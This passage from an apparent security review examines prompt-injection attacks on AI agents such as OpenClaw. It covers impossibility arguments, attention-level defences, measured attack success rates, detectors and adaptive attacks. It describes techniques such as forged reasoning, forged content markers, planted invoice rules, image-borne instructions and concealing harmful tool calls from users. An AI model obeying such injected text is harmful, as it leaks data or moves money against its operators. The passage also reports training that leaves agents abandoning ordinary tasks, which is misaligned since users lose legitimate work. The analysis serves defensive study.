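The third step is sound, and it supports the carefully worded conclusion that finite training can't guarantee the property. But the stronger claim in the last lines of the proof, that the property fails for some pair of texts, doesn't follow. Similarly, a finite number of tests can't prove that a calculator adds every pair of numbers correctly, but that doesn't mean it adds some pair incorrectly.

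A larger problem is that Semantic-Faithful Control isn't the same as resistance to prompt injection. An invoice with a fake filing rule differs in meaning from one without it, so a model could obey every plainly worded injection and still have the property, as long as it obeyed all encodings of each one equally. A model that files plain-text invoices but refuses encoded ones lacks the property, even if it never obeys an attacker. Pant and colleagues nevertheless treat the impossibility of guaranteeing Semantic-Faithful Control as proof that prompt injection can't be prevented.

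The experiment by Pant and colleagues adds little evidence. They tried five known attack techniques on two small open models, and both models refused every time. The wording and length of the answers changed, but they acknowledge that this does not strictly violate their property. Earlier research by other groups provides better evidence. They found meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

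It is still reasonable to argue that nobody can certify a standard model as immune by training it on examples. Even if the full theorem held, it would apply only to perfect prevention in one type of architecture. A model could still fail so rarely that most attackers would give up. Pant and colleagues also exclude systems where something outside the model makes the control decisions. If the gateway sends email only to three approved addresses, the agent can't email the ledger to any other address, whatever the model outputs.

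*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result, for filters that rewrite prompts before they reach a model. If such a filter treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it can't make every output safe. Safe prompts extend right up to a boundary, so a filter that changes none of them must also leave at least one prompt on the boundary unchanged. The result doesn't cover a rule that blocks a tool call, or a filter that rejects some emails outright, because such a filter treats two nearly identical prompts on either side of its threshold very differently.

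### Building the separation into the model

If the problem is that models process instructions and data the same way, developers could change that processing. *Can LLMs separate instructions from data?* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for how well models distinguish the two. According to Pant and colleagues' summary of the results, no model achieved high separation, and neither better prompts nor further training improved it much. Zverev and another team then built ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of untrusted tokens, so the same word enters the model as a different list of numbers depending on who supplied it.

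Heads of Security, by Shilov and colleagues, changes the model's attention. A model has many attention heads, each of which sets how much weight to give every earlier token. The surrounding software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat markers, and each head multiplies a token's weight by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the label. A head involved in following instructions can learn to give tool results almost no weight, while a head that copies names and amounts can keep using them. On Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, training adjusts only 46,080 numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

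Shilov and colleagues compared this with SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow an injection. The attack figures are for the strongest attacker they trained.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Attack success, Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Agent tasks completed without attack (AgentDyn benchmark), Llama-3.3-70B | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
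| Exam questions answered correctly after five worked examples (MMLU-Pro), Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

These are large reductions against adaptive attackers, though the researchers were testing their own method. The loss on AgentDyn is also large, although Llama completed about as many tasks as before, or more, on three other agent benchmarks. ASIDE did much worse, and with it GPT-OSS-20B almost entirely lost the ability to call tools, completing 10% of tasks on one benchmark and close to none on three others. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to this model themselves, so the result may be due as much to their adaptation as to ASIDE itself.

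An attacker with access to the weights of GPT-OSS-20B could still defeat Heads of Security. An attack that the researchers developed against this defence reached a 50% success rate using about three times as much compute as attacking the undefended model.

Pant and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply to unforgeable labels, such as those in ASIDE. A supplier can't forge the labels in Heads of Security either, yet the attacks show that a model can be vulnerable even when the theorem doesn't apply. The model has to read the invoice to file it, so the heads reduce their attention to untrusted text without cutting it off, and how the model uses the remaining information still depends on its training.

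Heads of Security can also make a model less likely to alert operators to attacks. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions, the unmodified model flagged 11% of them and the version with Heads of Security flagged 3%.

Shilov and colleagues don't present their method as a complete defence. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust, and strict separation doesn't suit tasks that require the agent to follow outside instructions. An operator can apply the method only to a model whose weights they have, which rules out most commercial models.

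### False data without any instruction

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that even if a future model could separate instructions from data perfectly, hostile data could still mislead the agent, for example by ending up in the arguments of a tool call.

For example, suppose a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a genuine-looking invoice with only the bank account number changed. The email contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The agent correctly reads the account number as data, but because the operator has authorised it to pay this supplier's invoices, it puts the number in the payment request and sends the money to the fraudster.

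This is ordinary invoice fraud rather than prompt injection, and separating instructions from data more reliably wouldn't help. The operator would need to check the account number against an independent record, such as earlier payments, and confirm any change with the supplier by phone.

### What the NCSC and OpenAI expect

In December 2025, two organisations said that a complete fix might never come. On 8 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an article by David C, who argued that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. He advised them to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it, and added that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

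In a post on Atlas on 22 December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company wrote that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees challenging, but expected continued testing and training to reduce the risk in practice.

Both statements are expert judgements rather than proofs. OpenAI's deserves slightly more weight because the company was selling the product and had a reason to sound more confident.

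In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, and that spotting one could be as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company recommended limiting agents the way businesses limit customer service workers, who can issue refunds only up to a set amount because some customers will lie. It also expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though not always at an acceptable cost. This is more optimistic than the December post, but people fall for scams, so doing better than they do is still far from a complete fix.

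The NCSC doesn't appear to have softened its view. In May 2026 it co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models. In one example, a phishing email makes an email-monitoring agent download malware. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

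Attack success rates have fallen. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero, though that result depended on safeguards around Anthropic's model as well as on the model itself.

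## How often attacks succeed against current models

The result of zero for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a document that reports the developer's tests. Anthropic ran Opus 5 through 129 browser scenarios containing injections by professional attackers, with ten attempts per scenario. All 1,290 attempts failed with a set of safeguards called auto mode on. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one success.

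Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products. An operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw may have none of its protections, so the result without safeguards is the better guide to how often attacks would succeed against a self-hosted agent.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. For Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards, the rate is 3.7% by attempt and 8.5% by scenario. The scenario rate rises with the number of attempts per scenario, so it means little unless the tester also reports that number.

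Even the rate per attempt depends heavily on the attacker and the task. Anthropic published several results for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, running without safeguards. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, expert attackers succeeded in 0.19% of attempts in a one-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on coding tasks. In the browser scenarios the rate was 31.5%.

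The tests differ in more than the type of task, so these numbers don't show that browsing is 160 times as dangerous as the tasks in the contest. The experts in the contest didn't know which model they were attacking, and each could score only one success per scenario against it, which lowers the rate. Shade had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, and it made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic picked browser test environments where the agent always sees the attack, whereas a real agent might never open the page.

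Letting the model reason before it acts also affects how often attacks succeed, but the direction varies by task. With reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 did worse against Shade on coding tasks (17.44%) but better in the browser (17.8%).

Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs around the model. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Probes alone cut Shade's success rate on coding tasks with Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%.

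### The Gray Swan competition

A public competition gives a broader comparison, because the same pool of people attacked models from many developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes.

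The organisers built 41 scenarios in which an agent used specialised tools, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. Each began with a prepared conversation that ended with the agent reading outside content, part of which the participant had written. The model then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The participant controls a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

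To win, an attacker usually had to hide the harm as well as cause it. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a judge scored whether the agent's reply to the user revealed the attack. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the program and two used only the judge. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment requirement because users tend to see only the final reply. The full record of tool calls is usually available but too long for most people to inspect.

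Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The concealment requirement makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment requirement in roughly half of those cases. The most resistant models acted in 1–3% of attempts, and for Opus 4.5 only about a quarter of the harmful actions were also concealed. Disclosure helps if somebody reads the reply, but the invoice agent runs in the background, so an attacker could succeed in emptying the ledger even if the agent then described exactly what it had done.

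Attacks succeeded most often against agents with specialised tools, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for graphical interfaces and 2.51% for coding. This order varied by model. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable with graphical interfaces than with tools, and 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it used graphical interfaces. Scores on a difficult science exam did not reliably predict resistance to attacks, which seemed to depend more on how each developer had trained its models.

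Inserting forged reasoning into the content was the most successful of the competition's 27 attack strategies, with a 4.3% success rate. That fits the high success rates Ye and colleagues found for it. But most of the competition's models ran with reasoning switched off, so this ranking may not hold for models with it switched on.

### Why 0.5% can understate the danger

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Someone emailing a stranger's agent would have to guess both.

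The reported success rates include beginners' attempts and experts' failed experiments, but a real attacker can experiment in private. OpenClaw is open source and anyone can pay to use the popular models, so an attacker can build a similar agent, test hundreds of wordings on it, and email the victim only the one that worked.

To test whether finished attacks keep working, the competition's organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. At least half of the attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models succeeded again on the same models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses therefore does best to develop attacks against a strong one.

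Some attacks need little adjustment for a new task. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A success rate of 0.5% per attempt mostly reflects how long it takes to find a good attack, so it is a poor estimate of the risk from an email containing an attack that somebody has already tested.

In other respects, the competition may make attacks look harder than they are. Attackers had only one turn, so they couldn't build trust over several messages or respond to what the agent did. Participants also chose which scenarios and anonymised models to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, so small differences between models mean little.

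### The newest models

All 13 models in the competition date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since improved on them. The newest results are for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported in October that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Most of these tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The result matters to operators because an agent that wakes every half hour is expensive to run on a large model.

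According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. The tests of its behaviour as an agent again left out the production safeguards. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes a slightly stronger claim, calling the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

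If Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test, Opus 5's numbers are a reasonable worst case for both. Some of those numbers come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks, which the organisers chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The Claude models had no additional safeguards in this test.

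The table gives results for models that reason before acting. The coding and browser columns show the share of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. The coding tests used probes as safeguards, and the browser tests used auto mode.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, without → with | Browser, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% → 0.18% | 3.70% → 0% |
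| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% → 0.41% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% → 2.09% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% → 0.09% | 0.93% → 0% |

Attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8 on every test. VentureBeat reports that the success rate for browser attacks was 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.93% against its successor, Sonnet 5. But the browser rate for Mythos Preview was 5.9% in the same article, while the rate for the later Mythos 5 was 29.7%. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the browser and on coding tasks, but did worse on the stored attacks. Operators can't assume that a newer or more expensive model will be safer for the job at hand.

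Models from other developers did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% was higher than Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts. These models ran with whatever safeguards their developers include in the public versions, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude, though Anthropic published the figures in its own card. The test predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

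OpenAI's reporting is harder to compare because, according to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Known attacks are the easiest to train against, and the results of Shilov and colleagues show how misleading a test limited to them can be.

Test results can also reflect safeguards that aren't listed as a separate setting. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, its injection tests include a fallback in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The results therefore measure the model and fallback together, so operators need to check whether the same fallback applies to their own connection.

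The absence of successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might encounter, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Anthropic instead selected strong attacks, which makes the result more impressive. But the attackers had only ten attempts per scenario, and a determined criminal may make more.

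### What repeated attempts do

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which grows quickly with *k* even when *p* is small.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% for 100.

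The prediction is close for ten attempts and far off for 100, probably because 4.7% is an average across scenarios where attacks succeed easily and others where they hardly ever do. For example, if attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the other 63%, the average is still 4.7%. But the chance of at least one success is 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, almost exactly as reported.

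That match doesn't prove that any scenario is immune. A mixture of easy and very hard scenarios would produce much the same curve, and 100 failed attempts are too few to distinguish an immune target from one that is compromised once in 10,000 attempts. Still, whenever targets differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many will eventually be compromised.

The same thing happens with newer models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single-attempt rate of 3.1% would imply 38% after 15 attempts if attempts were independent, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The clearest case is Shade's attack on Opus 5 in a graphical interface, which succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

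For an operator, this is better news than the formula suggests, but only on average. Some combinations of model, tools and task may resist hundreds of attempts, while others are much weaker than the published rate suggests. An operator can't tell from the average which kind they have. If the invoice agent resembles the weak scenario, with a success rate of 7.5% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within nine emails.

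The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the next attempt, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

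Irarrázaval (2026) tested an actual OpenClaw installation with a real inbox. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, he describes inviting the public to email his assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its only special protection was a few lines in the prompt telling it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of an email.

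After the challenge reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secrets never leaked. Some senders posed as administrators or claimed that an emergency required the file, and others wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes.

This is encouraging because the attackers were numerous and motivated and the set-up was ordinary. Irarrázaval saw in the model's reasoning that it referred back to his short list of rules. He had expected injection to be much easier and became less worried about it. If the 6,000 emails had been independent attempts of equal quality, zero successes would mean a true success rate below about 0.05%.

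The test was easier for Fiu to withstand than normal use in several ways. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails, because answering everyone would have cost too much. Attackers therefore had to get Fiu to break that rule as well, and they got no feedback to help them improve their attempts. Irarrázaval considers a back-and-forth of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate ones.

The attackers also all wanted the same file, which the rules named. A request for a credentials file looks suspicious in any email. The fake filing rule in the hostile invoice would be harder to spot, because it describes something an invoice agent might well do. Fiu had little legitimate work among which attackers could hide such a request.

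The test also differed from a real attack, in which the malicious email would arrive among normal correspondence. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. People had written to congratulate it on the Hacker News ranking. Irarrázaval at first processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made Fiu more suspicious of the rest. He removed that effect by giving each email a fresh context, but a note in memory could still influence later runs.

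Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, resisted attacks better in some settings than in others. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Results from an email contest therefore don't show how the same assistant would do with a browser, and they don't apply to small models, such as the one that emailed Android Authority's fake bank statement to a stranger.

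An attacker who never gets the model to obey can still run up the operator's bill and knock the agent offline, which a success rate doesn't measure. In this test, the emails used up more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended Fiu's Gmail account for three days because the traffic looked like fraud.

Irarrázaval himself still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions.

### From contests to crime

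The attacks in these tests came from contestants, hired experts, volunteers and Shade, a testing tool, so the results measure how often an attempt works, not how often criminals make one. In March 2026, OpenAI said that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, which is evidence that injection happens outside the laboratory. That comment doesn't include the number of agents reached or the amount stolen, so it can't be compared with the competition's 272,000 attempts.

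Real attacks are hard to count because victims may not notice them, which is why Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to be concealed. If an agent files an invoice, leaks the ledger and reports only the filing, the victim has no reason to suspect a leak. Having few known victims would therefore be weak evidence that operators are safe.

Attackers can also make use of a low success rate by reaching many agents at once. The tests mostly send many attempts at one target, but Anthropic points out that a single injection in a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 10,000 agents read such a page and 0.2% followed the injection, the attacker would control about 20 of them without having chosen a victim. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, the attacker would control about 310.

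The real outcome would probably be less even, because those rates are averages over many different attacks, and one text may work on most agents that share a model and set-up or on none of them. Thousands of operators run OpenClaw with the same standing files and default tools, so an attack that works on one installation has a good chance of working on others like it.

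## Warnings, training and detectors as defences

Thousands of OpenClaw installations share the same standing files and built-in defences. The gateway labels outside text with warnings and removes certain strings from it, and the model's developer has usually trained the model on examples of attacks. Some operators add a detector, a separate program that looks for injections. These defences mostly depend on the model or a filter recognising an attack, and they don't limit what the agent can do if both miss it.

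### Rules, markers and stripped tokens

The simplest defence is a written rule. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's system prompt for Discord forbids the model to follow instructions in external data. Without such a rule, the model has no explicit instruction against obeying a stranger's emailed request for the ledger. But even with the rule, the model still has to recognise that a passage is an outside instruction, which is hard with text like the fake filing rule in the hostile invoice.

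The prompt also needs to mark which text the rule covers. When OpenClaw passes on a supplier's email, it puts a security notice and an opening marker above the text and a closing marker below it. An attacker could type a closing marker in the middle of the email to make the rest seem to come from the operator. To prevent this, OpenClaw gives each pair of markers a random identifier and replaces any copies of the markers it finds in the email.

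OpenClaw has needed several fixes to catch near copies of the markers it puts around external content. A program searching for an exact string will miss a marker with one character changed, but a model may well read both versions the same way. *fix: harden external content marker sanitization* removes invisible characters that an attacker could use to split a copied marker, and *harden replaceMarkers()* catches copies written with spaces or tabs. Another change, *harden untrusted web tool transcripts*, made OpenClaw wrap the output of its browser tools by default. Operators can turn wrapping off for Gmail and scheduled jobs, but OpenClaw advises doing so only briefly, for debugging, with the agent isolated.

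OpenClaw also strips text that spells out special tokens. Some software for running models locally converts such text into real special tokens, which could let an email forge a system message. The filter covers the tokens of common open model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering. OpenClaw accurately says the filter "closes one specific tokenizer-layer bypass", but an attacker can still imitate the style of a trusted source without special tokens, as Ye and colleagues did with forged reasoning.

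*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences similar to OpenClaw's markers, but not the markers themselves. Spotlighting puts delimiters around outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, five stock attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average without a defence, 29.1% with spotlighting and 17.1% with sandwiching. Spotlighting made almost no difference against the one attack that imitated chat formatting, which succeeded 46.2% of the time without it and 45.7% with it.

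### Training and detectors

Developers train a model against injections by planting attacks in the data for ordinary tasks. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took on the same data without the attack. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

Training can make an agent too cautious. An agent that abandons a task whenever the data looks suspicious stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. In one experiment by He and colleagues, supervised training cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%.

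A detector leaves the model unchanged. The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases, and OpenClaw's code includes a short list of them. Products such as PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor use a classifier, typically a small language model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text.

Other detectors test how the text affects a model. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the tool results probably caused the call, rather than the user's request.

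### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The tests covered spotlighting, sandwiching, all the named detectors, and two forms of training against injections, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks.

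The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, usually against fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose methods that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used automated attackers that proposed a text and revised it based on the defended system's response. For the agent tests, a language model rewrote the text, with up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat and travel tasks.

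They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls before trying again, but didn't know whether a defence was present.

The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Meta SecAlign was 2%, but the automated search reached 96%. The attack worked against StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel's reported results showed almost no missed attacks, but the adaptive attacker bypassed it every time.

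The table shows results for defences added to two commercial models from 2025. In the search columns, a scenario counts as lost if any of the 800 attempts succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
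| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of scenarios. On Gemini, PIGuard was the most effective defence against the search, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

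Some defences did help at this budget. For example, spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would raise the rates for this model, but didn't test that.

People did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best contestant to try all 29 succeeded in 75%. The group result is not an even comparison, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario while the search ran only once.

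These conditions favoured the attackers because the search received the detectors' confidence scores, which someone emailing the invoice agent wouldn't see. But an attacker can download some detectors, such as PromptGuard, and test attacks on a private copy. The study shows that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but it doesn't show that nine out of ten hostile emails will.

### What a detector costs

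Even a detector that works well withholds genuine mail. Suppose the invoice agent receives 10,000 emails, 10 of them hostile, and the detector catches 90% of the hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would stop nine hostile emails and withhold about 100 genuine ones.

If 10 of 10,000 emails are hostile, a detector that catches nine of them and withholds 1% of the genuine emails would withhold about 100 genuine emails. The operator would lose, or have to check, about 11 genuine emails for each attack caught, and one attack would still get through. At 50 emails a day, the detector would withhold a genuine email about every two days.

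In general, if *h* is the share of mail that is hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of genuine emails withheld per attack caught is *f*(1 − *h*) / (*d* × *h*). The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are:

| Hostile mail | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Genuine emails withheld per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 11 |
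| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 1% | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.1 |

In the fourth row, attackers have learned to avoid the detector. It catches three attacks instead of nine but withholds just as much genuine mail. An operator who finds nothing wrong in dozens of withheld emails may also start releasing later ones without reading them properly.

False alarms add up when an agent reads many texts for one task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the agent reads 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. This may partly explain why some detectors reduced the number of completed tasks so much.

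Correct alarms can also stop an agent from completing its task. The detectors that He and colleagues tested discard the whole flagged tool result, including the data that the agent needs. Under the attack that imitated chat formatting, PromptGuard reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 32% without the detector. If the invoice agent used a detector like this, an attacker who couldn't hijack the agent could still stop it from filing an invoice by adding text that the detector would flag.

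### After 2025

The models that Nasr and colleagues attacked are now old, but later research raises similar concerns. In March, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) warned in *PISmith* that researchers still hadn't tested defences enough against adaptive attacks, and they trained an attacker to do so. In April, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) noted in *PIArena* that many defences that first looked effective had later shown limited robustness.

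Newer training helps. He et al. tested SecOPD, a recent training method, on Qwen3.6-27B with an automated attack search that made up to 248 attempts per task. The search succeeded on 70% of tasks against the original model and 30% against the trained one. Against GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, it succeeded on 92.5% of tasks.

### Images and the Discord defences

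Chen and colleagues tested the written rules and markers that OpenClaw uses for Discord. They built a simulated agent with OpenClaw's instructions, tools and warnings, and played a stranger in a Discord channel that the agent could read. In each of 100 tests, they tried to make the agent overwrite one of its standing files with a chosen sentence. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent made exactly the right tool call and wrote nothing that might alert people in the channel.

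Text-only attacks failed in all 100 tests on GPT-5.5, even though an automated attacker could make up to 1,600 attempts per test. They succeeded in 32% of tests on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker sent a text message and an image together, the success rate rose to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini.

The result for text suggests that OpenClaw's warnings and GPT-5.5's training worked well together, although the study didn't test the model without the warnings. A good result on one kind of input is also weak evidence about another. OpenClaw's filters remove strings from text, so they can't remove words that reach the model as part of a picture.

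The researchers also sent one of the images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent downloaded and ran a malicious script. This shows that the attack can work outside the simulation, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

The 90% figure also depends on the attacker making many attempts against a known model and getting feedback. In a separate test without OpenClaw, an image alone made GPT-5.5 call the attacker's chosen tool in 47% of 100 cases. Images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 only 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues placed the images in the user's part of the conversation, and they expect the attack to work less well when an image arrives as a tool result.

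The same separate test included some simple defences. A rule telling the model to treat text in images as data reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 14% on Gemini and from 47% to 11% on Opus 4.7, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. Having another model extract the text, and surrounding that text with warnings, brought the rates down to 5% on Gemini, 6% on Opus 4.7 and 21% on GPT-5.5. The attackers hadn't adapted to any of these defences, so the rates could be higher in practice.

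### When more attacks make worse training

The PIPETTE study, published in November 2026, examined how the choice of training attacks affects the defence. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks and saved each tool's successful attacks. They then trained two small models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, so they could compare the collections in four setups.

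The final test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks that the models had not seen in training. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of those attacks worked.

| Setup | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
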